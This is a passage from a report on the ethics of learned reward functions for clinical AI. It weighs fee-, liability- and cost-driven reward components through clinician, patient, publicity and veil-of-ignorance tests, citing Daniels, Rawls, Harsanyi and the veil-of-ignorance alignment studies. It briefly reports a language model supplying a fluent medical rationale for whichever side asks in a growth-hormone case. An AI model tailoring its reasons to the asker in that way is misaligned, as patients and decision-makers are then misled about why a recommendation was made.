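The proposal also distinguishes *allocative* decisions, which follow from an organisation's business or payment model, from decisions on behalf of an individual patient. Steering patients towards a hospital's own services is allocative, while weighing a patient's wishes against the severity of an illness and the quality of the years they have left is individual. The label would cover both and show when a recommendation considers saving resources or reducing risks to other patients. In the chest-pain reward, the fee and liability terms are allocative, and the balance between a missed heart attack and a wasted night is individual.

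At best, a label meets only the publicity condition. "Tuned to increase fee income" would be an honest entry, but patients would still have no reason to accept the tuning and no way to appeal it. Basu noted in March 2026 that no empirical data yet existed to fill in the labels, and tested how models respond to patients' values partly for that reason. Goldberg and colleagues expect the test cases to leak into the training data of new models, so testers would have to keep replacing them.

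### Objections and Daniels's replies

Rid argues that the relevance condition does not establish which reasons are good. One of Daniels's definitions is circular because it defines relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people accept as relevant, and fair-minded people as those who look for such reasons. Interpreting relevance as Rawls's public reason does not help much, because the arguments for and against the chemotherapy would both qualify. She concludes that relevance can only be a threshold. It excludes some options, such as refusing treatment because of race, and leaves several that are equally just. A fair procedure then chooses among them.

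In *Just health*, a set of replies to his critics, Daniels answers that his applications of the theory should already have made this view clear. He does not expect people to agree on reasons, so they may have to vote. He thinks they should deliberate first, so that even the losers can see that the winning side had relevant reasons.

Rid's interpretation seems right for a reward component. The threshold rules out the opioid payment and the lawsuit reason, but it cannot determine whether one missed heart attack is as bad as 100 wasted nights or 300. Choosing 300 instead of 100 would lower the cut-off for admission from about 1% to 0.3%. Someone has to choose a number, and people who would have preferred another one can still accept that the choice was fair.

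Daniels and colleagues compare the choice to tossing a coin to decide who starts a game. When people have no principle to settle a question but agree on a fair process, they can treat the result as fair rather than merely put up with it. Unlike the result of a coin toss, a decision about health care can later turn out to be wrong, if people come to accept a principle that conflicts with it. Until then, Daniels and colleagues think the decision should stand, because the possibility of a better principle does not help anyone decide.

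The conditions may also encourage decision-makers to hide their real reasons behind respectable ones. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, points out that almost any criterion has some relevance to getting value for money in health care. Decision-makers therefore have a long list of acceptable reasons, which they must balance by an intuition they cannot fully explain. They can give in to a powerful lobby and then report that the balance seemed right.

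His example is the breast cancer drug Herceptin. In 2005, newspapers and patient groups in Britain demanded it for early-stage disease, before the European regulator had received the data to assess its safety for that use. The health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said she wanted it widely used and met staff from a local health authority that had refused to bypass licensing. The authority reversed its decision after the meeting.

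Badano concedes that publicity still helps. An official is unlikely to announce that the authority paid for Herceptin to please a drug company or to end pressure from the minister. Publicity removes the worst reasons, but officials can still give good reasons that did not actually drive the decision. The growth-hormone case suggests that this problem will get worse, because a language model can supply a fluent medical rationale for whichever side asks.

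A learned reward offers some protection that a committee lacks. An analyst can compare the stated reason with the estimated effect of lawsuits or fees, and a published L leaves less room for intuition. If a hospital treated one missed emergency as equal to 100 wasted nights for a condition where admissions are profitable, but only 10 for a similar condition where they lose money, it would have to explain the difference. A hospital could still choose a high number everywhere because it wants full beds.

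Badano suggests replacing relevance with a stricter condition, under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. They would compare people's claims in pairs and would not add up small burdens across a group. Applied strictly to chest pain, this would favour one patient with a missed heart attack over any number of patients who each spend a night in hospital needlessly. That result would also suit a hospital that profits from admissions. Badano notes that some versions allow adding up burdens in certain cases, and chest pain would need one of those versions.

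Kant's warning about the powerful ruler also applies to the forum where people judge the reasons. A hospital that picks the panel, writes the briefing and sets the timetable can get its reason accepted without hiding anything. The money at stake makes this tempting. Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the growth-hormone paper, is quoted in Harvard Magazine estimating that insurers could redirect billions of dollars by approving 3% less care across the system.

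Daniels recognised part of this problem early. In Ontario, the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee, and he wanted anyone designing a fair procedure to take this seriously. *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* explains that the later *Open and inclusive* report goes further, calling for the public to take part directly and influence the outcome, and for organisers to bring in people who would not normally contribute. For a chest-pain panel, this would mean several patients rather than one, including some who had to pay for an admission themselves, and a chair whom the hospital cannot dismiss.

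Daniels and colleagues add that a panel's independence depends on who appoints its members and on what terms. Courts can protect that independence, but vested interests can capture courts too. Daniels and colleagues accept that no process is safe from abuse and that the remedy is always political. When a group of Chinese health ministers asked Daniels whether accountability for reasonableness "works", he could not give an evidence-based answer, although he thought researchers could measure its effect on whether people see decisions as legitimate.

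## Choosing without knowing one's position

A doctor on a clinician panel knows that patients can sue her, a patient panellist knows whether his own chest pain turned out to be serious, and a hospital manager knows how much a full ward earns. In the veil test, an organiser asks people to choose a rule as if they did not know which of these positions was theirs, to keep them from favouring their own side.

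The economist John Harsanyi used this idea in papers from 1953 and 1955, and Rawls first published his version, the *original position*, in 1957. They disagreed about what people would choose.

### Equal chances or unknown odds

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. A rich man who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is stating a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose as though he had the same chance of being anyone in either society. With n people, that chance is 1/n. If U₁ is one person's well-being under a rule, U₂ the next person's, and so on, his expected well-being is

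(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n

For someone with an equal chance of being anyone, expected utility is the average of everyone's utility, so a rational person chooses the rule with the highest average. He must also judge each person's position by that person's tastes. Harsanyi's example is a student dormitory that serves a lot of fish, which one should judge by whether the students like fish. Someone judging a night in hospital for a patient who dreads hospitals would have to imagine it with that patient's dread.

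Rawls hides more from the people choosing. They do not know their class, their talents or what they want from life, and they cannot estimate their odds of ending up in any position, but they do know general facts about economics and psychology. Rawls argues that they would roughly follow *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off position is best. His principles of justice guarantee a decent minimum, so people would gain little by gambling for more, and other principles might leave them in a position they could not accept, such as serfdom.

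Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a general rule. In one of his examples, you live in New York and can have either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying there tomorrow. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin you should stay, however safe the plane is. In his medical example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the drug goes to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, although the healthy patient would gain far more from it.

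In a postscript, Harsanyi quoted Rawls's reply in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), which said that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle" and was not meant for deciding how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept". He argued that a country also has to decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most ill. He asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply.

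Rawls had already conceded that maximin can go wrong. If one option yields either 0 or n and another yields either 1/n or 1, maximin always picks the second, which Rawls agreed is irrational once n is large enough. He answered that the basic institutions of a society never present such a choice. Medicine often does, because a hospital rule can impose a small burden on thousands of people to spare one of them a disaster. The analyst also usually has some estimate of the odds. Anyone who applies maximin to an admission rule therefore needs a moral reason to ignore those odds, and cannot simply cite Rawls.

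Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Harsanyi's model expresses an ideal of impersonality and adds everyone's well-being into one sum. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Someone may think that two patients should not suffer heart attacks to spare 998 others a dull night, and a more accurate calculation would not refute that view.

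### A thousand patients with chest pain

A system that maximises the invented hospital's reward admits every low-risk patient. If an engineer removes the liability term, the system sends them all home. The people behind the veil are therefore choosing between admitting all low-risk patients and discharging all of them.

The organiser begins by listing the affected positions, the number of people in each, and what each option does to them. Here is a list for 1,000 patients, with invented losses in arbitrary units:

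| Position | People | Discharge everyone | Admit everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a heart problem that only a night in hospital would catch | 2 | −200 each | −0.3 each |
| Suffers an infection or a false alarm if admitted | 40 | 0 | −5.3 each |
| Would be fine either way | 958 | 0 | −0.3 each |
| Total | 1,000 | −400 | −500 |

The organiser then asks panellists to assume they could be anyone on the list, and tells them everything else that is known, including these numbers and how reliable they are. The panellists choose a decision rule and apply it. Finally, the organiser assigns each panellist a position and asks whether they still accept the choice.

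The average loss is 0.4 per patient with discharge and 0.5 with admission, so Harsanyi's rule favours discharge. The worst-off person loses 200 with discharge and 5.3 with admission, so maximin favours admission. Harsanyi's result is fragile, because a third missed heart problem would reverse it by raising the total loss from discharge from 400 to 600. Maximin is not sensitive enough to the total loss. It would still favour admission if every patient lost 150 from the stay, a total loss of more than 150,000 to prevent a loss of 400.

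*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without known odds: maximin, the assumption of equal chances, minimax regret and Hurwicz's criterion. Under minimax regret, people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where a person's regret is how much better off they would have been under the other option. The largest regret is 199.7 for discharge and 5.3 for admission, so this rule favours admission. Hurwicz's criterion ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst positions, and it also favours admission unless the best position gets more than 99.8% of the weight. Of the four rules, only the equal-chance rule depends on how many people are in each position.

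### How much caution to allow

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule between the average and maximin. People assume an equal chance of being anyone but give extra weight to the worse outcomes. One way to do this is to start from the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied by the square of its probability:

- Discharge: −200 + 0.998² × 200 = −0.80
- Admission: −5.3 + 0.96² × 5 = −0.69

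With this moderate degree of caution, admission becomes the better choice. So two panels could agree on every number in the table and still choose differently because one is more cautious. Weithman, in *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak gives the people choosing more information than Rawls's ideal of impartiality allows. He accepts that her rule may suit some questions of distribution but does not think it suits the one Rawls asked.

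Harsanyi's theory raises a different worry about extra caution, because it treats the size of a loss as already reflecting the risks people would take to avoid it. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that they want the $1,000 very badly, not that they enjoy gambling. If the organiser got the figure of −200 by asking what risks people would run to avoid a heart attack, the figure already includes their dread, and an extra weight for caution may count it twice. The organiser should therefore record how the losses were estimated, and let panellists add caution only if the estimates leave it out.

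The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added prices to the choice in the 1990s. He imagined that wealth was fairly distributed, that everyone knew what each treatment cost and achieved, and that nobody knew their own chance of falling ill. He asked what health insurance most people would buy under those conditions. Dworkin thought few would pay for insurance that would keep them alive in a permanent vegetative state, because the same money could do them more good earlier in life. He thought a just health service would provide roughly what these prudent buyers would choose.

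The table leaves out cost. At Quinn and colleagues' figure of about $17,000 extra per admission, admitting all 1,000 patients would cost $17 million more, or $8.5 million for each heart problem caught. Most prudent buyers would surely spend the money on something else. A maximin chooser could ignore the cost as long as no one who paid a share of it became worse off than the patient with the missed heart problem.

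Daniels adapted Rawls's theory to health care in *Just Health Care* (1985), arguing that illness restricts what people can do with their lives. On this view, a heart attack that disables someone at 45 is a grave loss because it ends so many plans, and a wasted night hardly matters. In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), he imagined people who did not know their own age and had to budget health care over a whole life. They might accept different rules for the young and the old, since anyone who lives long enough will live under both. The same argument would not justify different rules for men and women, and it helps little with lawsuits, because most patients never become doctors.

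### Who goes on the list

The table includes only patients. Suppose the two missed heart problems lead to lawsuits, and two clinicians each lose 60 through stress and damaged reputations. The total for discharge falls to −520, while admission stays at −500. The average now favours admission, although nothing has changed for any patient.

The table omits damages because they are a transfer. If an insurer pays a patient $2.3 million, the patient gains what the insurer loses. Counting only the insurer's loss would make discharge look worse than it is. Lawyers' fees and days in court use up resources, so a fuller table would include them. Treating the payment as neutral is also an approximation, because the money may matter much more to a disabled patient than to an insurance company. If so, damages make discharge a little less bad than it appears in the table.

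The organiser has to make a moral choice about whether to include clinicians before anyone goes behind the veil. Clinicians can suffer badly when patients sue them, and leaving them out because they are not patients looks like the kind of favouritism the veil is supposed to prevent. But including them means patients may spend a night in hospital to spare clinicians distress that the legal system causes and could reduce. It is probably best to include clinicians but also publish the result without them.

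The result also depends on how the hospital treats its staff. Admission has the better average only if each clinician loses more than 50. If the hospital supported doctors through a lawsuit and reduced that loss from 60 to 40, discharge would again have the better average, at −480. The hospital could then help its doctors directly instead of keeping a liability component in the reward.

Other omissions can matter as much. If one person waiting for a bed loses 30 because low-risk patients have filled the ward, the total for admission falls to −530 and the average favours discharge, even with the clinicians included at their original loss. Maximin can change just as easily because it depends only on the worst-off position. If one of the 1,000 patients is uninsured and the bill ruins him, a loss of 250, he becomes the worst-off person and maximin favours discharge.

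Treating patients as a single group can also hide the fact that some start out worse off. Badalov, Blackler and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, examine American rules for rationing ventilators and intensive-care beds in the pandemic, which generally gave priority to the patients most likely to benefit. Poor housing, dangerous jobs and limited access to doctors had already left people in some minority groups with more chronic illness, so the rules tended to rank them lower. Black, Hispanic and Native American patients died of COVID-19 at about 1.9 to 2.4 times the rate of white patients, which Badalov and colleagues attribute mainly to social conditions. Someone behind a veil would want to know about these groups before agreeing to a rule. For chest pain, the organiser could divide the list by insurance, distance from the hospital, and whether patients have anyone at home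 to call an ambulance.

### The tree-harvesting experiments

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) proposed choosing principles for AI systems from behind a veil of ignorance, by asking what principles people would choose if they knew neither their social position nor their own moral beliefs. He argued that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from what people do, because people can be wrong. He also argued that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, building it into machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

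Gabriel expected the answers to differ for a personal assistant, a company's product and a system used in public services such as health care. For all of them, he thought people would probably require safety and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggested people would want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

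He and several colleagues then tested the method in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 2,508 people in five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed the comprehension questions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies the researchers presented them as people. The fields ranged from sparse to dense, so some positions were much better than others.

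Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could help those who started with the worst fields, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. A random half chose before learning which field they had, and the other half chose afterwards.

| Study | Participants recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% confidence interval) |
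|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a virtual field | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels for the principles | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

An odds ratio of 1 means the veil made no difference. If half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did so. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and the 9.3 from the small first study is probably too high.

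After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative cases were people whose first choice had benefited them but would now leave them worse off. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept to it when it stopped benefiting them. The veil therefore seems to have made people's commitment to the worst-off more durable, but not their commitment to the largest total. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by standing by a principle.

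Most participants seemed to care about fairness, not only about protecting themselves. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk and 2.5% or less for politics. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." Participants gave these explanations after the harvest, however, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

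The wording of the options mattered. In the first four studies, participants chose between collecting trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged" and collecting "as many trees as possible". In the fifth, Weidinger and colleagues called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed bar charts of what each would do, and the veil's effect on choices was no longer significant. In the fourth study, the veil made people more generous even though they knew the other players were programs that could not benefit. Both results suggest that people were responding partly to the word "disadvantaged". So when an organiser shows different versions to random halves of a panel, as in the patient test, one version should use plain labels.

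The studies support the procedure more than they support any particular conclusion about medicine. They show that ordinary people can follow the exercise, and that hiding their position changes what they choose. But the stakes were a bonus of at most £1.50, and each of the four positions was about equally likely, whereas a panel on chest pain has to weigh the interests of two people in 1,000 against everyone else's. The worst-off players also started with the worst fields, while low-risk patients look alike on arrival and the two with a missed heart problem are unlucky. People may feel they owe more to someone who starts with a disadvantage than to someone who is unlucky later.

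The participants also had only two options. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people preferred a mixture that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximized the total. A chest-pain panel should have a similar mixed option, such as sending patients home with a firm appointment within 72 hours.

### Ventilators behind the veil

Karen Huang and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance on a medical decision during the first year of the pandemic. They told American participants that a hospital had one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whichever patient received it would live to 80. Half the participants judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. The others first imagined having a 50% chance of being either patient and said what they would want for themselves.

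In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 people in the main analysis, 77% of those asked to imagine that they could be either patient wanted the younger one to have the ventilator. Of those who had done this exercise, 61% then judged it morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who had not. The difference was largest among people aged 60 and over (62% compared with 33%), although the study had only 110 participants of that age. The exercise seems to have countered some self-interest, since older people had more reason to dislike a rule that favours the young.

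An earlier experiment by Huang's group suggests that the equal odds mattered. 735 people considered whether a self-driving car should hit a wall and kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians. Those who imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten were more willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who imagined a 90% chance of being the passenger, although both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions.

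The ventilator experiment cannot show whether people were using Harsanyi's rule or maximin, because both favour giving the ventilator to the younger patient. Harsanyi's rule does so because the younger patient has more years to gain. Maximin does so because the worst outcome is then dying at 65, whereas under "first come, first served" it is dying at 25. An organiser who wants to know which rule people use should choose a case like the 1,000 patients, where the two conflict.

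The exercise was also hard to follow. In the smaller study, roughly half of the veil group failed at least one comprehension check. The share was far lower in the comparison group, but that group had fewer checks to pass. The main finding held when the researchers included everyone, but a panel would need more time and help than an online survey provides.

### Rules and bedside decisions

The veil test is best suited to setting the system's default, because people behind a veil of ignorance can judge a standing rule but not a decision about one patient. A woman with chest pain already knows her age, her family history and how she feels about hospitals, and nobody should ask her to forget them when she decides whether to stay. Doctors cannot do much with the test at the bedside either. Badalov and colleagues point out that by the time a patient reaches intensive care, it is too late for clinicians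 to correct for the social conditions that made the patient ill.

Nobody can actually get behind Rawls's veil, as Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) note in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*. The people who choose the default will still know who they are, and a surgeon who imagines being a patient will still imagine it as a surgeon. The organiser can recruit people from every position on the list and compare their choices, as in the clinician test. If clinicians still choose admission much more often than patients do, the exercise has not removed their self-interest.

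Hiding information from the AI system to get the same impartiality is a different procedure, and it can backfire. Hertwig and colleagues describe a widely used American program that selected patients for extra care without any information about race. It used past spending as a measure of illness, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The program would have needed a better measure of illness to treat Black patients fairly.

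## Where the four tests disagree

The four tests agree on only one of the five components in the table below. Two of the components appeared earlier in this report, namely admitting patients for fear of a lawsuit and performing caesareans for the fee. The other three are withholding antibiotics to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, refusing a drug that costs too much for the health it brings, and following a hospital rule that a specialist must approve certain treatments.

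A verdict is *measured* if someone has collected votes, ratings or decisions on a question close to the test's, and *argued* if it is based on the terms of the test and other kinds of evidence. Nobody seems to have run any of the tests in full on a learned reward, so even the measured verdicts are provisional.

| Component | Clinician test | Patient test | Publicity test | Veil test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
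| Admitting low-risk chest pain for fear of a lawsuit | Could go either way (argued) | Probably remove (argued) | Remove (argued) | Remove on the average; keep the admissions under maximin (argued) |
| A caesarean encouraged by a higher fee | Remove (argued) | Remove (argued) | Remove (argued) | Remove (argued) |
| Withholding antibiotics to slow resistance | Keep as a rule, but give it little weight in a case (measured) | Nearly even when people are well (measured); probably remove at the bedside (argued) | Keep (argued) | Keep for mild infections (argued) |
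| Refusing a drug above a cost-effectiveness limit | Probably keep as a rule (argued) | Keep before illness, with exceptions (measured); often remove after it (argued) | Keep if the reason for the figure is relevant (argued) | Keep on the average; doubtful under maximin (argued) |
| Requiring a specialist's approval | Keep a flexible version (measured, through hospital committees) | Keep if it causes no dangerous delay (argued) | Depends on the reason (argued) | Keep, with an emergency exception (argued) |

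### The caesarean and the chest pain

Few obstetricians would maintain on reflection that a higher fee should influence whether they operate. Mothers who are physicians have fewer caesareans than other mothers, and "we operated because it pays better" gives a woman no reason to accept surgery. People behind a veil of ignorance would not want the threshold for surgery to depend on the fee. They might want obstetricians to operate readily, in case they turn out to be the rare baby in trouble, but they would want this in every hospital, including those where a caesarean loses money.

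A particular caesarean may still be right. Removing the fee from Johnson and Rehavi's model eliminates only the caesareans that the fee had added, and every woman who needs one for her health still gets it.

The tests disagree about admissions driven by fear of lawsuits. The hospital's legal risk gives patients no reason to stay, and patients who saw their own risk chose admission less often, though nobody asked them about lawsuits. Doctors might be ashamed of that fear, or they might value the care it prompts.

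Behind the veil of ignorance, the invented losses for 1,000 patients favoured discharge on average and admission under maximin. Maximin supports the admissions but not the fear of being sued, because it applies equally to patients who cannot sue.

### Withholding antibiotics

Every course of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria to spread, so one person gets the benefit and other people bear part of the cost. Ribers and Ullrich (2024), in *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, express this trade-off in a formula for suspected urinary infections. The laboratory takes about three days to confirm whether bacteria are present, and the doctor has to decide before then:

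payoff = −α·y·(1 − d) − β·d

Here y is 1 if the patient has a bacterial infection and 0 if not, and d is 1 if the doctor prescribes at once and 0 if the doctor waits. The weight α is the harm that waiting does to an infected patient, and β is the harm from the resistance that one prescription promotes. If the chance of infection is p, waiting does an average harm of αp and prescribing does a harm of β. The doctor should therefore prescribe at once when p is greater than β/α.

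In an earlier paper, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, Ribers and Ullrich (2020) estimated this ratio from the decisions of Danish general practitioners. The average was 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.13. By the formula above, the average doctor prescribes at once if the probability of an infection is above 56%, and a doctor one standard deviation below average does so above 43%.

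Danish doctors earn nothing by prescribing, so fees do not directly distort the estimate. But the estimate combines whatever guidelines have taught doctors with their own conscience, and perhaps with worry about side effects. Only the part that comes from guidelines or hospital programmes is institutional.

Doctors more readily endorse restraint in prescribing antibiotics than practise it. *Tensions in Antibiotic Prescribing* (Metlay, 2002) reports a postal survey from spring 2000, answered by 400 generalists and 429 infectious disease specialists. More than 80% agreed that doctors should reserve newer antibiotics for patients with resistant bacteria.

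The survey also described a 55-year-old man with uncomplicated pneumonia. Guidelines still recommended older drugs for such patients, but both groups of doctors tended to prefer newer ones, especially the specialists. The doctors ranked the risk of contributing to resistance last among seven factors in their choice, below cost and ease of use. Yet 94% of the specialists considered resistance a major threat to public health, and only 22% thought that they themselves prescribed too many antibiotics.

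The survey is old, but later research has found similar results. A review of hospital studies, *Understanding the complexities of antibiotic prescribing behaviour in acute hospitals*, found that most doctors outside infectious disease and microbiology departments saw resistance as a distant threat. Some family doctors think resistance is mainly a problem for hospitals. In *Primary care practitioners' experiences managing urinary tract infections*, a German general practitioner gives this as a reason for having other priorities.

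*Impartiality and infectious disease* (Dao, Douglas and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 158 members of the public online, almost all of them American. After reading a short explanation of resistance, participants rated what doctors in general should do, and what their own doctor should do for them, on a scale from 1 (always put the individual patient first) to 7 (always put society first). The average was 4.04 for doctors in general and 3.79 for their own doctor. Since the midpoint is 4, the average participant leaned very slightly towards society in general and very slightly towards the patient when they were the patient.

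A quarter of a point is a small difference, and the scenarios concerned mild infections that clear up without treatment. When people thought about doctors in general, 45.5% put society first and 39.2% put the individual first.

These participants were not waiting for a prescription. Surveys about what people would do at a consultation give mixed results. In *Who says what to whom through what channel?*, research on messages for urgent-care patients, 82% of 602 people who had read about resistance thought they were likely not to press for antibiotics. In a Liberian household survey, *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Related to Antibiotic Use and Antibiotic Resistance*, 57.1% were willing to wait and see whether their symptoms changed, but 62.7% said they were dissatisfied if a doctor prescribed no antibiotics. Someone with a painful infection would probably be less patient than either group,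 and may well press for antibiotics in a real consultation.

Restraint in prescribing antibiotics does better behind the veil. A person with a mild infection who waits loses a few days of comfort, whereas a person with a resistant infection may die, so both maximin and the average can support restraint. They no longer support it if the doctor suspects sepsis. The worst outcome is then death whether the rule is to treat or to wait, so maximin favours neither, and the average depends on the odds, which strongly favour treating. The publicity test gives a similar result for mild infections. A patient can recognise "We want this drug to work for the people who will need it most" as a relevant reason, provided that they can come back quickly if they get worse.

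The harm from restraint in prescribing also depends on how well doctors diagnose. Ribers and Ullrich (2020) simulated two ways to cut prescribing by about a quarter. Making doctors care more about resistance reduced the number of bacterial infections treated at the first visit by 20%. Giving doctors a computer's prediction for each patient, without changing their priorities, reduced it by 13.2%. A patient panel could reasonably accept restraint with the 13.2% reduction but reject it with the 20% reduction.

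### Refusing a drag on the budget

A health service with a fixed budget can limit what it pays for an improvement in health. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) measures improvements in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which combine the length of life gained with its quality. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates. When a limit does keep a drug out of a hospital, the records show doctors hardly ever choosing it. A reward learned from those records may give the drug a low value, as if it did not work.

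Clinicians see both sides of such a limit. In *How much will Herceptin really cost?*, Barrett, Roques and colleagues (2006) objected that NICE had recommended the breast cancer drug for early disease without providing extra money or suggesting which services to cut. A doctor who has to find the money would probably accept a rule that sets some limit, even if they wanted an exception for their next patient.

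Citizens who have time to study the problem mostly accept a limit as well. *Addressing the affordability of cancer drugs* (Bentley, Peacock and colleagues, 2019) reports on five two-day panels held in four Canadian provinces in 2016, with 115 participants. A sixth panel brought some of them together with people from an earlier event. Participants questioned a cancer doctor and a patient representative, then took the role of policymakers. Most thought a new drug that raised the cost per patient from $15,000 to $30,000 was worthwhile only if patients lived at least 12 months longer, which is at most $15,000 for each additional year of life. These were not only the views of healthy people, since 43 of the 115 participants had a chronic disease.

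An earlier panel of 24 people in Vancouver reached a similar position. According to *Trade-offs, fairness, and funding for cancer drugs*, nobody wanted to fund everything, and most wanted a marked improvement in health before paying twice as much.

For *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (2020), Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues interviewed eight of the 24 members of a forum that met for three weekends in 2017 and discussed cases ranging from dental braces to Alzheimer's disease. Before the forum, several thought the budget could cover all basic care. Afterwards, all eight accepted that it could not. But five also held that the health service should always pay to treat life-threatening conditions, a large exception that would exempt many of the drugs a limit is meant for.

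Larger surveys suggest the same mixture of solidarity and thrift. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, people were willing to pay about €41,000 per QALY, close to the official reference value. However, the researchers had chosen the amounts on offer around that value, which may have nudged people towards it. In *Views and opinions of the general public*, another Dutch survey, respondents supported only two of four real, expensive medicines and had little enthusiasm for higher premiums.

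There is less evidence about people who have fallen ill and want a drug that the limit excludes. Three of the Canadian panels recommended that patients already taking a drug be able to stay on it if the health service stopped funding it. Those panellists seem to have expected patients in the middle of treatment to see a limit differently.

Illness alone does not seem to change people's priorities for others. *Value judgment of new medical treatments* (Nicolet, van Asselt and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,253 members of the Dutch public and 1,389 patients which of two imaginary patients should receive a new treatment. The two groups had similar priorities. But the patients were choosing for strangers, and patients whose own treatment depended on the choice might answer differently.

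Some of the anger at a limit may also come from poor information. Testing Treatments' *On being sucked into a maelstrom* reprints the account of a British doctor with breast cancer who joined the campaign for Herceptin, believing that it offered a 50% benefit. She declined the drug after learning that this meant an improvement of 4 to 5 percentage points for her, which the risk to her heart roughly cancelled out. This is a single anecdote, and another well-informed patient might still reject the limit if the drug would give her an extra year.

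### Requiring a specialist's approval

Hospitals commonly apply this rule to antibiotics. In *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, 79% of the American children's programmes surveyed required prior approval for at least some drugs. Of those, 61% let doctors start a restricted drug overnight and get approval later to continue it.

Flexibility seems to matter to hospitals. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* found that strict advance approval of prescriptions was not feasible at any of the four hospitals studied, but all four accepted a modified version, as well as a scheme in which staff reviewed prescriptions afterwards. The hospitals' committees took a median of 95 days to approve these measures. A committee's approval is weaker evidence than a vote by the doctors who have to follow the rule,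 but it is the closest thing to a measurement of their opinion.

No comparable evidence shows what patients think. A patient with sepsis at three in the morning would surely object to waiting while someone woke a specialist. If the first dose can go ahead, the same patient has little to lose from a second opinion later that morning. People behind a veil of ignorance would probably also want the overnight exception, because it protects whoever would be worst off under the rule.

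Whether a drug restriction passes the publicity test depends on the hospital's reason for it. *The Economic Impact of Starting, Stopping, and Restarting an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* describes a hospital that restricted drugs mainly because they were expensive, hard to dose, toxic or new. A patient can accept protection from a toxic drug as a reason without further explanation. Cost can also be a relevant reason, if the hospital explains who benefits from the savings.

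A stated reason also needs evidence. *Point–Prevalence of Antimicrobial–Related Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Hospitalized Older Adults* comes from a country where doctors in other specialties need an infectious disease specialist's approval for many antimicrobials, a rule meant to prevent resistance and unnecessary cost. The study found no significant difference in potential drug interactions between patients who had a specialist consultation and those who did not, so a hospital could not use these data to defend such a rule as a safeguard against interactions.

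A hospital can also keep the approval rule while removing its influence from the reward. Doctors who expect a long wait for approval may order a weaker drug, and the inferred reward will then undervalue the restricted one. If the engineer corrects this, the system can recommend the better drug and send the request to the specialist.

### Four sources of disagreement

Most of these splits come from four differences between the tests, and changing one of them can reverse a verdict.

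The tests disagree partly about whose interests count. Suppose a Danish patient has a 40% chance of a bacterial infection. If only the patient matters, and we ignore side effects, β is zero and the doctor should prescribe at once. If β/α is 0.56, the doctor should wait for the laboratory result, even though the patient is just as ill. GPT-4's answer also depended on whose interests counted in the growth-hormone case that Harvard Magazine reported.

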